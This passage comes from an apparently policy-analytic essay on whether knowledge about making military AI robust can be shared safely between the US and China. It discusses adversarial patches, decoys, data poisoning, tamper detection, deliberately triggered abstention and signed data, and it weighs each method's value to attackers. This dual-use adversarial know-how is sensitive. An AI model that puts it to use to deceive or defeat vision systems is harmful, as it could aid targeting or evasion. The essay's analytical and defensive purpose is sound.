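The board's procedures would carry over to robustness methods better than its presumption in favour of disclosure. Someone has to represent the units that plan deception, because scientists preparing an exchange may not know which deceptions those units rely on. Someone else has to argue for crisis stability, or the planners will defend every option, including those with a negative $v$. The yearly review also suits robustness methods, since a method worth withholding now may be public within a year.

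Telling a rival that its early-warning system can be fooled would be the closest parallel to telling a software company about a flaw. The disclosure would need enough detail for the rival to fix the problem, and that detail might reveal how the sharer knew.

### What the US–China dialogue has covered

Washington and Beijing have begun to talk about AI but have not yet publicly mentioned the robustness of military systems. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, traces the talks to President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, when he and Xi Jinping agreed to start them. The previous official talks on AI were two years earlier.

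The first session of the AI dialogue took place in September as part of US-China trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After Xi's visit to Washington that month, both governments announced the standing dialogue and the channel for AI incidents. Their statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), describe an exchange of views on the risks and benefits of AI, which the American statement calls "super intelligence". Neither mentions weapons. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of exchanging methods for testing advanced models and said he also expected to exchange practices for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

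The talks came closest to addressing the use of AI in battle at the Shenzhen summit on 19 November. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, the presidents agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA did not find the agreement in any written statement from the talks. China's official news agency, Xinhua, quoted Xi as saying only that the two countries should prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes.

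Human approval would protect against only some deceptions. An officer who has to confirm each strike may notice that a "tank" is made of rubber, but one who approves only the operation as a whole won't see the decoy. The Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* (volny.centrum.cz) notes that Washington hasn't said which kind of approval it means. Neither kind helps against a pattern that hides a truck from the software, because the software never shows the officer the truck.

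Military officers from the two countries meet outside Bessent's dialogue. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) describes talks on crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November and on unsafe encounters at sea and in the air in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November. The two militaries are also drafting a memorandum on preventing accidents. The article doesn't mention AI in connection with any of these. An exchange on military robustness would therefore have to combine the subject matter of Bessent's dialogue with the officers from the other meetings.

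Kahl has proposed something close to it, in which the two countries would exchange principles for testing AI in reconnaissance, command and weapons systems, and document their processes, but share no code. That would keep the exchange close to general knowledge about robustness, where China already has most of what it could learn. He also warns that the transparency needed to build confidence may expose weaknesses or help spies. His proposal comes from an unofficial dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University, and neither government has publicly taken it up.

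In July 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reported a benefit of safety talks that the formula leaves out. Former US officials think the talks show Washington where China is advancing and where it is vulnerable. Chinese officials can learn the same about the United States from those talks. If either side asked how to resist a particular kind of decoy, the other would learn that it fears that decoy.

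## Whether any robustness knowledge is defensive only

Diplomats who want something safe to share with a rival might ask for robustness knowledge that is "defensive only". The phrase can mean that the knowledge makes nobody better at counter-AI, or that the sharer keeps every option it wants to keep after the rival adopts the knowledge.

Whether knowledge helps attackers is a separate question from whether sharing it takes away a deception the sharer wants to use. A certified defence against patches is nearly useless to an attacker, because the proof holds whatever pattern the attacker prints. But sharing it would hurt a sharer that planned to hide trucks under small patches. Software that generates false launch signals to test a missile-warning system would help an attacker, including one who targets the sharer. But if the sharer has concluded that spoofing a nuclear warning system would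 harm itself, sharing the software takes away no option it wants.

### Descriptions of failure

A list of the ways AI can fail looks like the safest thing to share because it contains no attack software. The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues is the best-known such list. For AI that classifies or predicts, it sorts attacks by what the attacker wants, controls and knows. The attacker may want to make the system unavailable, make it give wrong answers or extract private information. The attacker may control the training data, the model, the inputs or the source code, or may only be able to query the system.

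A patch on a truck roof is clearly an attempt to cause wrong answers by controlling part of the input. The PLA's idea of tying up an opponent's processors resembles what Vassilev and colleagues call an energy-latency attack, which requires only the ability to send inputs.

The taxonomy is slightly useful to an attacker. It names the standard attack algorithms, lists defences that have failed, and reports that recent attacks on models the attacker can only query typically take fewer than 1,000 queries. It also describes how people have evaded AI in practice. Among 4,600 web page images that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain, researchers found 100 that attackers had altered to fool it. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred the images rather than computing perturbations. An officer planning deceptions could learn from this to try crude methods first.

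But a country loses nothing by sharing the taxonomy, because anyone can download it. It cites part of a literature that grew by more than 11,000 papers between 2021 and July 2024, so it mostly saves readers time. It could also give the United States and China common terms for their new channel on AI incidents, where "the model was poisoned" could otherwise mean several things.

A description of how a particular system fails is useful to attackers, and sharing it can put the sharer at a disadvantage. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024), a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy on unofficial US–China dialogues, warns that a country which reveals that AI in its critical infrastructure is not robust shows rivals what to target. If the sharer instead describes a failure in the rival's system, the rival can fix it, and the sharer loses any deception that relied on it.

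### Protecting data and inputs

Some protections clean the data before training instead of changing the model. One early method, which Vassilev and colleagues describe, trains the model with and without each example and drops the examples that lower its accuracy. Other methods look for examples that differ from the rest.

The developer then has to make sure that nobody changes the cleaned data. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) describes a way to do this for sound recordings. The method uses SHA-256, a public function that turns any data into a 256-bit fingerprint. Nobody knows a practical way to find different data with the same fingerprint. For each recording, a program separately fingerprints the sound file and the features the model learns from. It joins the two fingerprints to the recording's identifier and label, and fingerprints the result. It then fingerprints the recordings' fingerprints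 in pairs, and repeats this until only one, called the root, is left.

If an intruder changes a single label, the root changes, and the training program stops before loading any data. Checking one recording out of a million takes about 20 fingerprints, because halving a million 20 times leaves about one.

Unlike most robustness methods, this scheme is almost useless to an attacker, because an opponent who knows exactly how it works still can't forge a signed root without the signing key. Once the rival has the scheme, the sharer can no longer alter the rival's files after they are signed. The sharer can still park a dummy launcher where the rival's drones will film it, and the rival would then sign an unaltered image of the dummy, probably mislabelled as a real launcher.

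Authenticated sensor links have similar limits. If a drone signs each video frame, its ground station can reject false frames that an opponent inserts in transit. The signature doesn't help when the camera films a net, a patch or a rubber gun. Radar is harder to protect, because the object that reflects a pulse can't sign the echo. Satellites can sign their navigation messages, but an opponent can record the genuine signals and rebroadcast them late, which shifts the position a receiver calculates. Digital signatures have been public since the 1970s, so a rival with unsigned links probably lacks the money or time to sign them, rather than the knowledge.

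Filters for poisoned data are less clearly defensive, because an attacker who has the filter can test poisoned examples against it until some get through. Filters also work best when the attacker controls a large share of the data. Vassilev and colleagues cite a proof that limits what any defence can do against poisoning aimed at a whole subgroup, such as one type of vehicle. They also cite a result that nobody can tell a hidden trigger from a natural feature of the data without assuming something about the attack. A country that shares its filters therefore loses its crude poisoning attacks but keeps some of the careful ones.

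Some methods of protecting data are themselves attacks. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (2026) surveys ways for owners to protect pictures by making them useless for training or by planting traces that later prove copying. *Provable Watermarking for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2025) proposes that people who poison their own data to protect it should add a hidden mark, so that authorised users can recognise the poisoned data. An army could protect its drone footage this way in case a rival steals it, but the same knowledge would help it corrupt footage that it wants the rival to collect.

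### Abstention

A weapon that holds fire when its input looks suspect will hit fewer wrong targets, but an opponent can trigger this deliberately. Suppose a drone fires only when its camera and heat sensor agree. A vehicle's crew can make the two disagree by covering the engine with an insulating blanket, without knowing anything about the drone's model.

Much of the research on abstention has treated any refusal of an altered input as a success. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) instead assigns a loss to refusals, which is larger when the alteration is smaller. The loss for each input is the larger of the loss from a wrong answer and the loss from a refusal. Suppose the loss is 1 for a wrong answer, 0.8 for refusing a barely altered picture, and 0.1 for refusing a heavily altered one. An attacker who can cause refusals with faint changes then causes 80 per cent as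 much loss as one who causes wrong answers.

An army would choose these numbers differently for different systems. Refusing is about as bad as missing the truck for a drone hunting trucks, but far less bad than firing for a system that might kill people on a bus.

Abstention mostly threatens deceptions meant to make a weapon fire at the wrong thing, and only when the input looks suspect. A convincing decoy would still work. The effect of abstention on hiding depends on what a drone does after it declines to classify a truck. If the drone flies on, hiding becomes easier, because the crew only has to make the truck look odd. If the drone sends the location to an operator, an odd-looking truck attracts attention, and the crew is worse off than if it had stayed under a tree.

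When a missile-warning system is uncertain, it has to report that uncertainty to people and other sensors quickly enough for them to check. If it reports nothing, leaders who fear a hidden attack may launch earlier.

### Tramèr's theorem

A sharer might offer only a method for detecting that a picture has been tampered with, and not one for recognising what it shows, which seems to give away less. Guest and Williams include anomaly detection, which covers inputs very unlike the training data, among the lower-risk topics because it works as a safeguard and doesn't improve performance. They considered whether sharing would spread dangerous capabilities or reveal secret ones, but not how it would affect the sharer's ability to deceive the rival's AI.

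*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proved that detecting tampering and classifying tampered pictures correctly are closely related problems. The proof concerns a classifier that can either label a picture or refuse to. Tramèr calls it a detector, but "tamper detector" avoids confusion with the object detectors on drones. A tamper detector is robust at distance $\epsilon$ for a picture $x$ if it labels the untouched $x$ correctly and, for every altered version within $\epsilon$ of $x$, either refuses or gives the right label. The distance could be, for example, the largest change to any one pixel.

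The theorem turns any such tamper detector into an ordinary classifier, which never refuses and is robust at distance $\epsilon/2$. Given a possibly altered picture $\hat{x}$, the new classifier works as follows:

1. Run the tamper detector on $\hat{x}$. If it gives a label, return that label.
2. If it refuses, search all pictures within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for one that it accepts, and return the label of that picture.
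3. If there is none, guess.

Suppose an attacker has changed $x$ into $\hat{x}$ by no more than $\epsilon/2$. If the tamper detector accepts $\hat{x}$ at once, its label is right, because $\hat{x}$ lies within $\epsilon$ of $x$. If it refuses, the search can't come up empty, because $x$ itself lies within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ and the tamper detector accepts $x$. The search may find some other picture $x'$ first, but $x'$ can't be far from $x$:

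$$d(x, x') \;\le\; d(x, \hat{x}) + d(\hat{x}, x') \;\le\; \frac{\epsilon}{2} + \frac{\epsilon}{2} \;=\; \epsilon$$

Within $\epsilon$ of $x$, the tamper detector refuses every picture that it would otherwise get wrong. Since it accepted $x'$, the label is correct.

A toy case shows why the distance halves. Suppose each picture is a single number, with trucks at 0 and buses at 10. The tamper detector labels anything up to 1 "truck" and anything from 9 "bus", and rejects everything in between. It is robust to changes of up to 8, since a truck moved to 8 is still rejected. For an input of 4, the new classifier searches from 0 to 8 and finds only the label "truck". For an input of 5, it searches from 1 to 9, finds both labels and may pick the wrong one. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

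The new classifier is extremely slow. If a picture has 1.2 million numbers and each may move by up to two steps in either direction, the search covers $5^{1{,}200{,}000}$ pictures, and nobody knows an efficient way to do this for a neural network. Tramèr still finds the result informative because the method needs no more training pictures than the tamper detector did, and evidence he cites suggests that robust classifiers are limited by the amount of training data rather than by computing power.

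He also proved the reverse, that a classifier robust at $\epsilon/2$ yields a tamper detector robust at $\epsilon$. The detector accepts a picture only if every picture within $\epsilon/2$ gets the same label. It is slow too, and it rejects some untouched pictures.

Tramèr used the theorem to check published claims about 14 tamper detectors, comparing the claimed robustness of each with that of the best ordinary classifiers at half the distance. Twelve of the claims implied a classifier far better than any that existed. One paper, for example, claimed 75 per cent accuracy at a given distance, when the best classifier reached only 30 per cent at half that distance. Most of the developers had tested only against fixed attacks. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), the earlier re-test of ten such methods, had found that many failed even against an attacker who didn't know which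 one was in use.

For a state considering a "detection only" exchange, the theorem has two consequences. If the method works as well as claimed, the rival also receives, in principle, a classifier that resists changes half as large, limited only by the computing its search requires. A drone in flight couldn't run that search, but an intelligence service with a few important photographs might approximate it. If the method seems to work very well, it is probably weaker than its developers think, so the sharer gives away less than it fears and the rival may trust the method too much.

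The theorem doesn't cover printed patches, as Tramèr notes. His proof needs a measure of distance in which the total distance after two steps is never more than the sum of their lengths, and patch size isn't such a measure. If one small patch is added in the top left corner of a picture and another in the bottom right, each step changes only a small area, but the smallest single patch that covers both is the whole picture. Decoys also fall outside the theorem, because nobody alters the picture.

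The sharer's main loss doesn't depend on the theorem. A patch hides a truck only until someone takes a closer look. If the rival's software detects a printed pattern at a spot on the road, the rival can send another drone there, even if the software didn't recognise the truck. Sharing a good method for detecting patches therefore hurts a sharer that relies on them nearly as much as sharing a method for recognising the objects they hide.

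### Hardening for one function

Rivals could restrict an exchange to a single purpose that both approve of, such as sparing hospitals or avoiding false nuclear alarms. Whether that limits the damage to one's own means of deceiving the other's AI depends on whether they share the algorithm, the trained model or the data.

Work on the hospital case is technically easy to start. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) used Faster R-CNN, a standard object detector, to mark the red crosses on the tents and trucks of a mobile military hospital. Suppose the sharer hardens such a detector so that mud, shadow or an adversarial patch can't make it miss a cross, and offers it to the rival.

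The whole algorithm can also be used for targeting. Faster R-CNN learns to find whatever people have labelled in its training pictures, whether crosses or rocket launchers. The hardening procedure is equally general, so sharing it "for hospitals only" relies on the recipient's promise, because nothing in the method prevents other uses.

A rival could reuse part of the trained model to detect other targets. To find crosses on tents and trucks, the model must detect some features of tents and trucks, and the rival could continue training it on launchers. Public models offer much the same head start, so the rival gains little unless the resistance to patches survives the extra training, which the sharer could test beforehand. An attacker could also use the model without further training. An army that wants to bomb hospitals could use it to find them, and an army that wants to protect its missile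 carriers could compute a pattern that the model mistakes for a red cross.

The data may be the riskiest part to share. A model learns to tell an ambulance from an ordinary army truck by seeing both, so a good training set for recognizing hospitals and ambulances also contains many labelled pictures of other military vehicles, which makes it close to a training set for targeting. The sharer could reduce the risk by using old, public or foreign vehicles for these pictures, though this would probably make the model less accurate.

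It might also ask the rival to prove that the pictures never went into a targeting model. *Training Witnesses* (2026) proposes a way to show that particular data were not used in a training run, and notes that full cryptographic proofs of training still work only for tiny networks or with very heavy computation. Such evidence covers only the runs that the rival submits for checking, and an army could train another model in secret. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes protocols, designed for language models, that certify statistical facts about training data without revealing the examples. A rival might use similar protocols to show that its hospital model was trained on pictures of enough hospitals.

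Hospitals can also identify themselves, which requires much less of the rival's software. *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (2023) notes that protected sites can already use light signals, radio signals or radar beacons, or send their satellite coordinates to the warring parties, and argues for showing the emblem across the electromagnetic spectrum. A drone then needs a receiver and a rule against attacking marked sites, neither of which would help the rival recognise trucks. The law already forbids misusing the emblem, so the sharer loses no lawful deception. However, an army that ignores the law would receive a list of hospitals to attack, and one that obeys it could still infer that troops are fighting near a field hospital. Digital signatures would make a beacon hard to copy, but soldiers could still move a genuine one onto a missile carrier.

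The parts of an early-warning system differ in how well they transfer to other uses. The algorithm that checks satellite data against radar is general, and a rival could adapt it to drones that combine a camera with radar. A model trained to recognise the heat of a rocket launch through one satellite's sensor would be of very little use for recognising trucks. Recordings of real launches would reveal how well the sharer's satellites see, which is probably too secret to share for any purpose.

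The sharer would also need to keep launch detection separate from the related task of telling warheads from decoys in mid-flight. A nuclear power counts on its decoys to get past missile defences, so it would lose an option it values if it helped a rival identify them. Launch detection happens minutes earlier, while the rocket is still burning and before it releases any decoys. An exchange could therefore be limited to launch detection and procedures, such as who must confirm an alarm, and with which second sensor, before it reaches a head of government.

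### Robustness and the people being watched

So far, "costless" has referred only to options that the sharer wants for itself. *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Albert, Penney and colleagues, 2020) considers other people's options. Its main example is facial recognition. To the software, a protester hiding from the police and a bank robber wearing a mask are the same kind of attacker, so making the software robust removes a means of evasion from both. The paper objects that DARPA, when announcing its research on robust defences in 2019, said machine learning must be safe and impossible to deceive without saying whom it must be safe from.

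They illustrate the danger with an imagined contest. Dissidents cover their faces, and the state trains its software to recognise partly covered faces. The dissidents switch to patterned clothing, and the state responds by using a robustness toolkit released by the Chinese company Baidu. The dissidents try printed glasses, and the state switches from faces to identifying people by their irises or the way they walk. Each of the state's defences leaves the dissidents with fewer ways to hide, and the last is more invasive than the first.

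Hardening a system can also stop people from inspecting it. Some attacks reveal whether a particular photograph was in a model's training data, which a person might need to know before going to court. Defences against these attacks protect the company that trained the model as well as the people in the data.

Albert and colleagues recommend that vendors refuse to harden systems for clients who use them to violate human rights, and that tools record how people use them and shut down when misused. They admit that voluntary measures have done little to stop abuse of commercial spyware. Guest and Williams say that in US–China dialogues, a government should ask what the other side considers misuse before sharing a technique to prevent it. China, for example, requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values".

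The argument applies quite directly to states. When a rival's drones watch the sharer's trucks, hardening the drones' AI takes away the sharer's means of hiding. But a method for finding people in camouflage can also move from the rival's army to its police, so refugees and protesters inside the rival's territory may lose more than the sharer's soldiers do. A sharer that cares about these civilians can't treat sharing the method as harmless, even if its own forces never use camouflage against AI.

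One reply from critics is that the evasion was never reliable. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, tested two tools that alter photographs before people post them online, so that models trained on them will fail to recognise those people later. One of them, Fawkes, had more than 500,000 downloads. A company that can run the tool can train a model that resists it. Users also can't change a picture once somebody has copied it, so the picture has to fool every future model, including ones built with better methods. On this view, robustness takes away a false sense of security.

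That reply is strong for posted photographs but weaker for masks, which a protester can change before the next march. A truck crew is more like the protester, because the truck has usually moved by the time next month's software finds it in last month's video. The reply applies better to things that stay put, such as a camouflaged depot, because the rival can search its old footage again each time its software improves.

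Another reply is that robustness also protects people from fraud. Vassilev and colleagues report that ID.me, which checks faces for several US state agencies, recorded more than 80,000 attempts to fool it in the second half of 2020. People used masks, deepfakes or pictures of others to try to claim unemployment benefits. This doesn't refute Albert and colleagues, who accept that evasion serves criminals as well as dissidents, but it does mean that refusing to harden such systems also harms people.

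A critic could also point to Baidu's part in the scenario. A state with its own AI companies doesn't need a foreign government to supply robustness methods, so withholding them does little to protect that state's dissidents. The argument for withholding them matters more where the rival would have to import the method and the people to apply it.

*Adversarial for Good?* (Albert, Delano and colleagues, 2021) reviewed the impact statements that researchers attached to papers for a leading AI conference in 2020. Most of the researchers working on adversarial attacks and defences assumed that robustness is desirable in any context, and that attackers are bad and defenders good. This is reasonable for a self-driving car reading a stop sign, where hardly anyone benefits from an error, but not for a weapon or a surveillance camera, whose targets have good reason to want errors. *Adversarial Machine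 Learning for Social Good* (2023) treats socially useful attacks as a research field of its own.

### The candidates compared

The ratings in the table are judgements. They assume that the rival adopts what it receives and that the sharer has ruled out spoofing nuclear warning systems and misusing protected emblems.

| Candidate | Useless to an attacker? | Costless to the sharer? |
|---|---|---|
| General taxonomy of failures | Nearly; it works as a reading list | Yes, because it is public |
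| Failures of a particular system | No | No |
| Signed training data and sensor links | Nearly | Mostly; it ends file tampering and the insertion of false frames |
| Filters for poisoned data | No; attackers can test against them | Only if the sharer doesn't plan crude poisoning |
| Abstention rules | Partly; they show how to cause refusals | Depends on whether a refusal alerts an operator |
| Detection of tampering | No; attackers can test against it | No, if the sharer relies on patches |
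| Hardened emblem detector | No; it can help find hospitals or fake the emblem | The model mostly, the algorithm and data no |
| Emblem beacons and hospital positions | No, if the receiver ignores the law | Yes |
| Procedures for confirming a missile launch | Nearly, if they leave out thresholds and sensor details | Yes, if they exclude sorting warheads from decoys |

Signed data and procedures for confirming launches come closest to meeting both standards while still giving the rival some protection. Signatures stay secure even when the rival knows how they work, and they don't stop decoys, camouflage or adversarial patches from working. Launch procedures mainly prevent errors that the sharer also wants to prevent. A general taxonomy does as well in the table, but the rival already has it.

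Knowledge of how to harden target detectors is the least purely defensive kind of robustness knowledge, whatever the sharer intends. A sharer that wants to protect hospitals would do better to agree with its rival on a beacon and a rule for respecting it than to give it a hardened detector.
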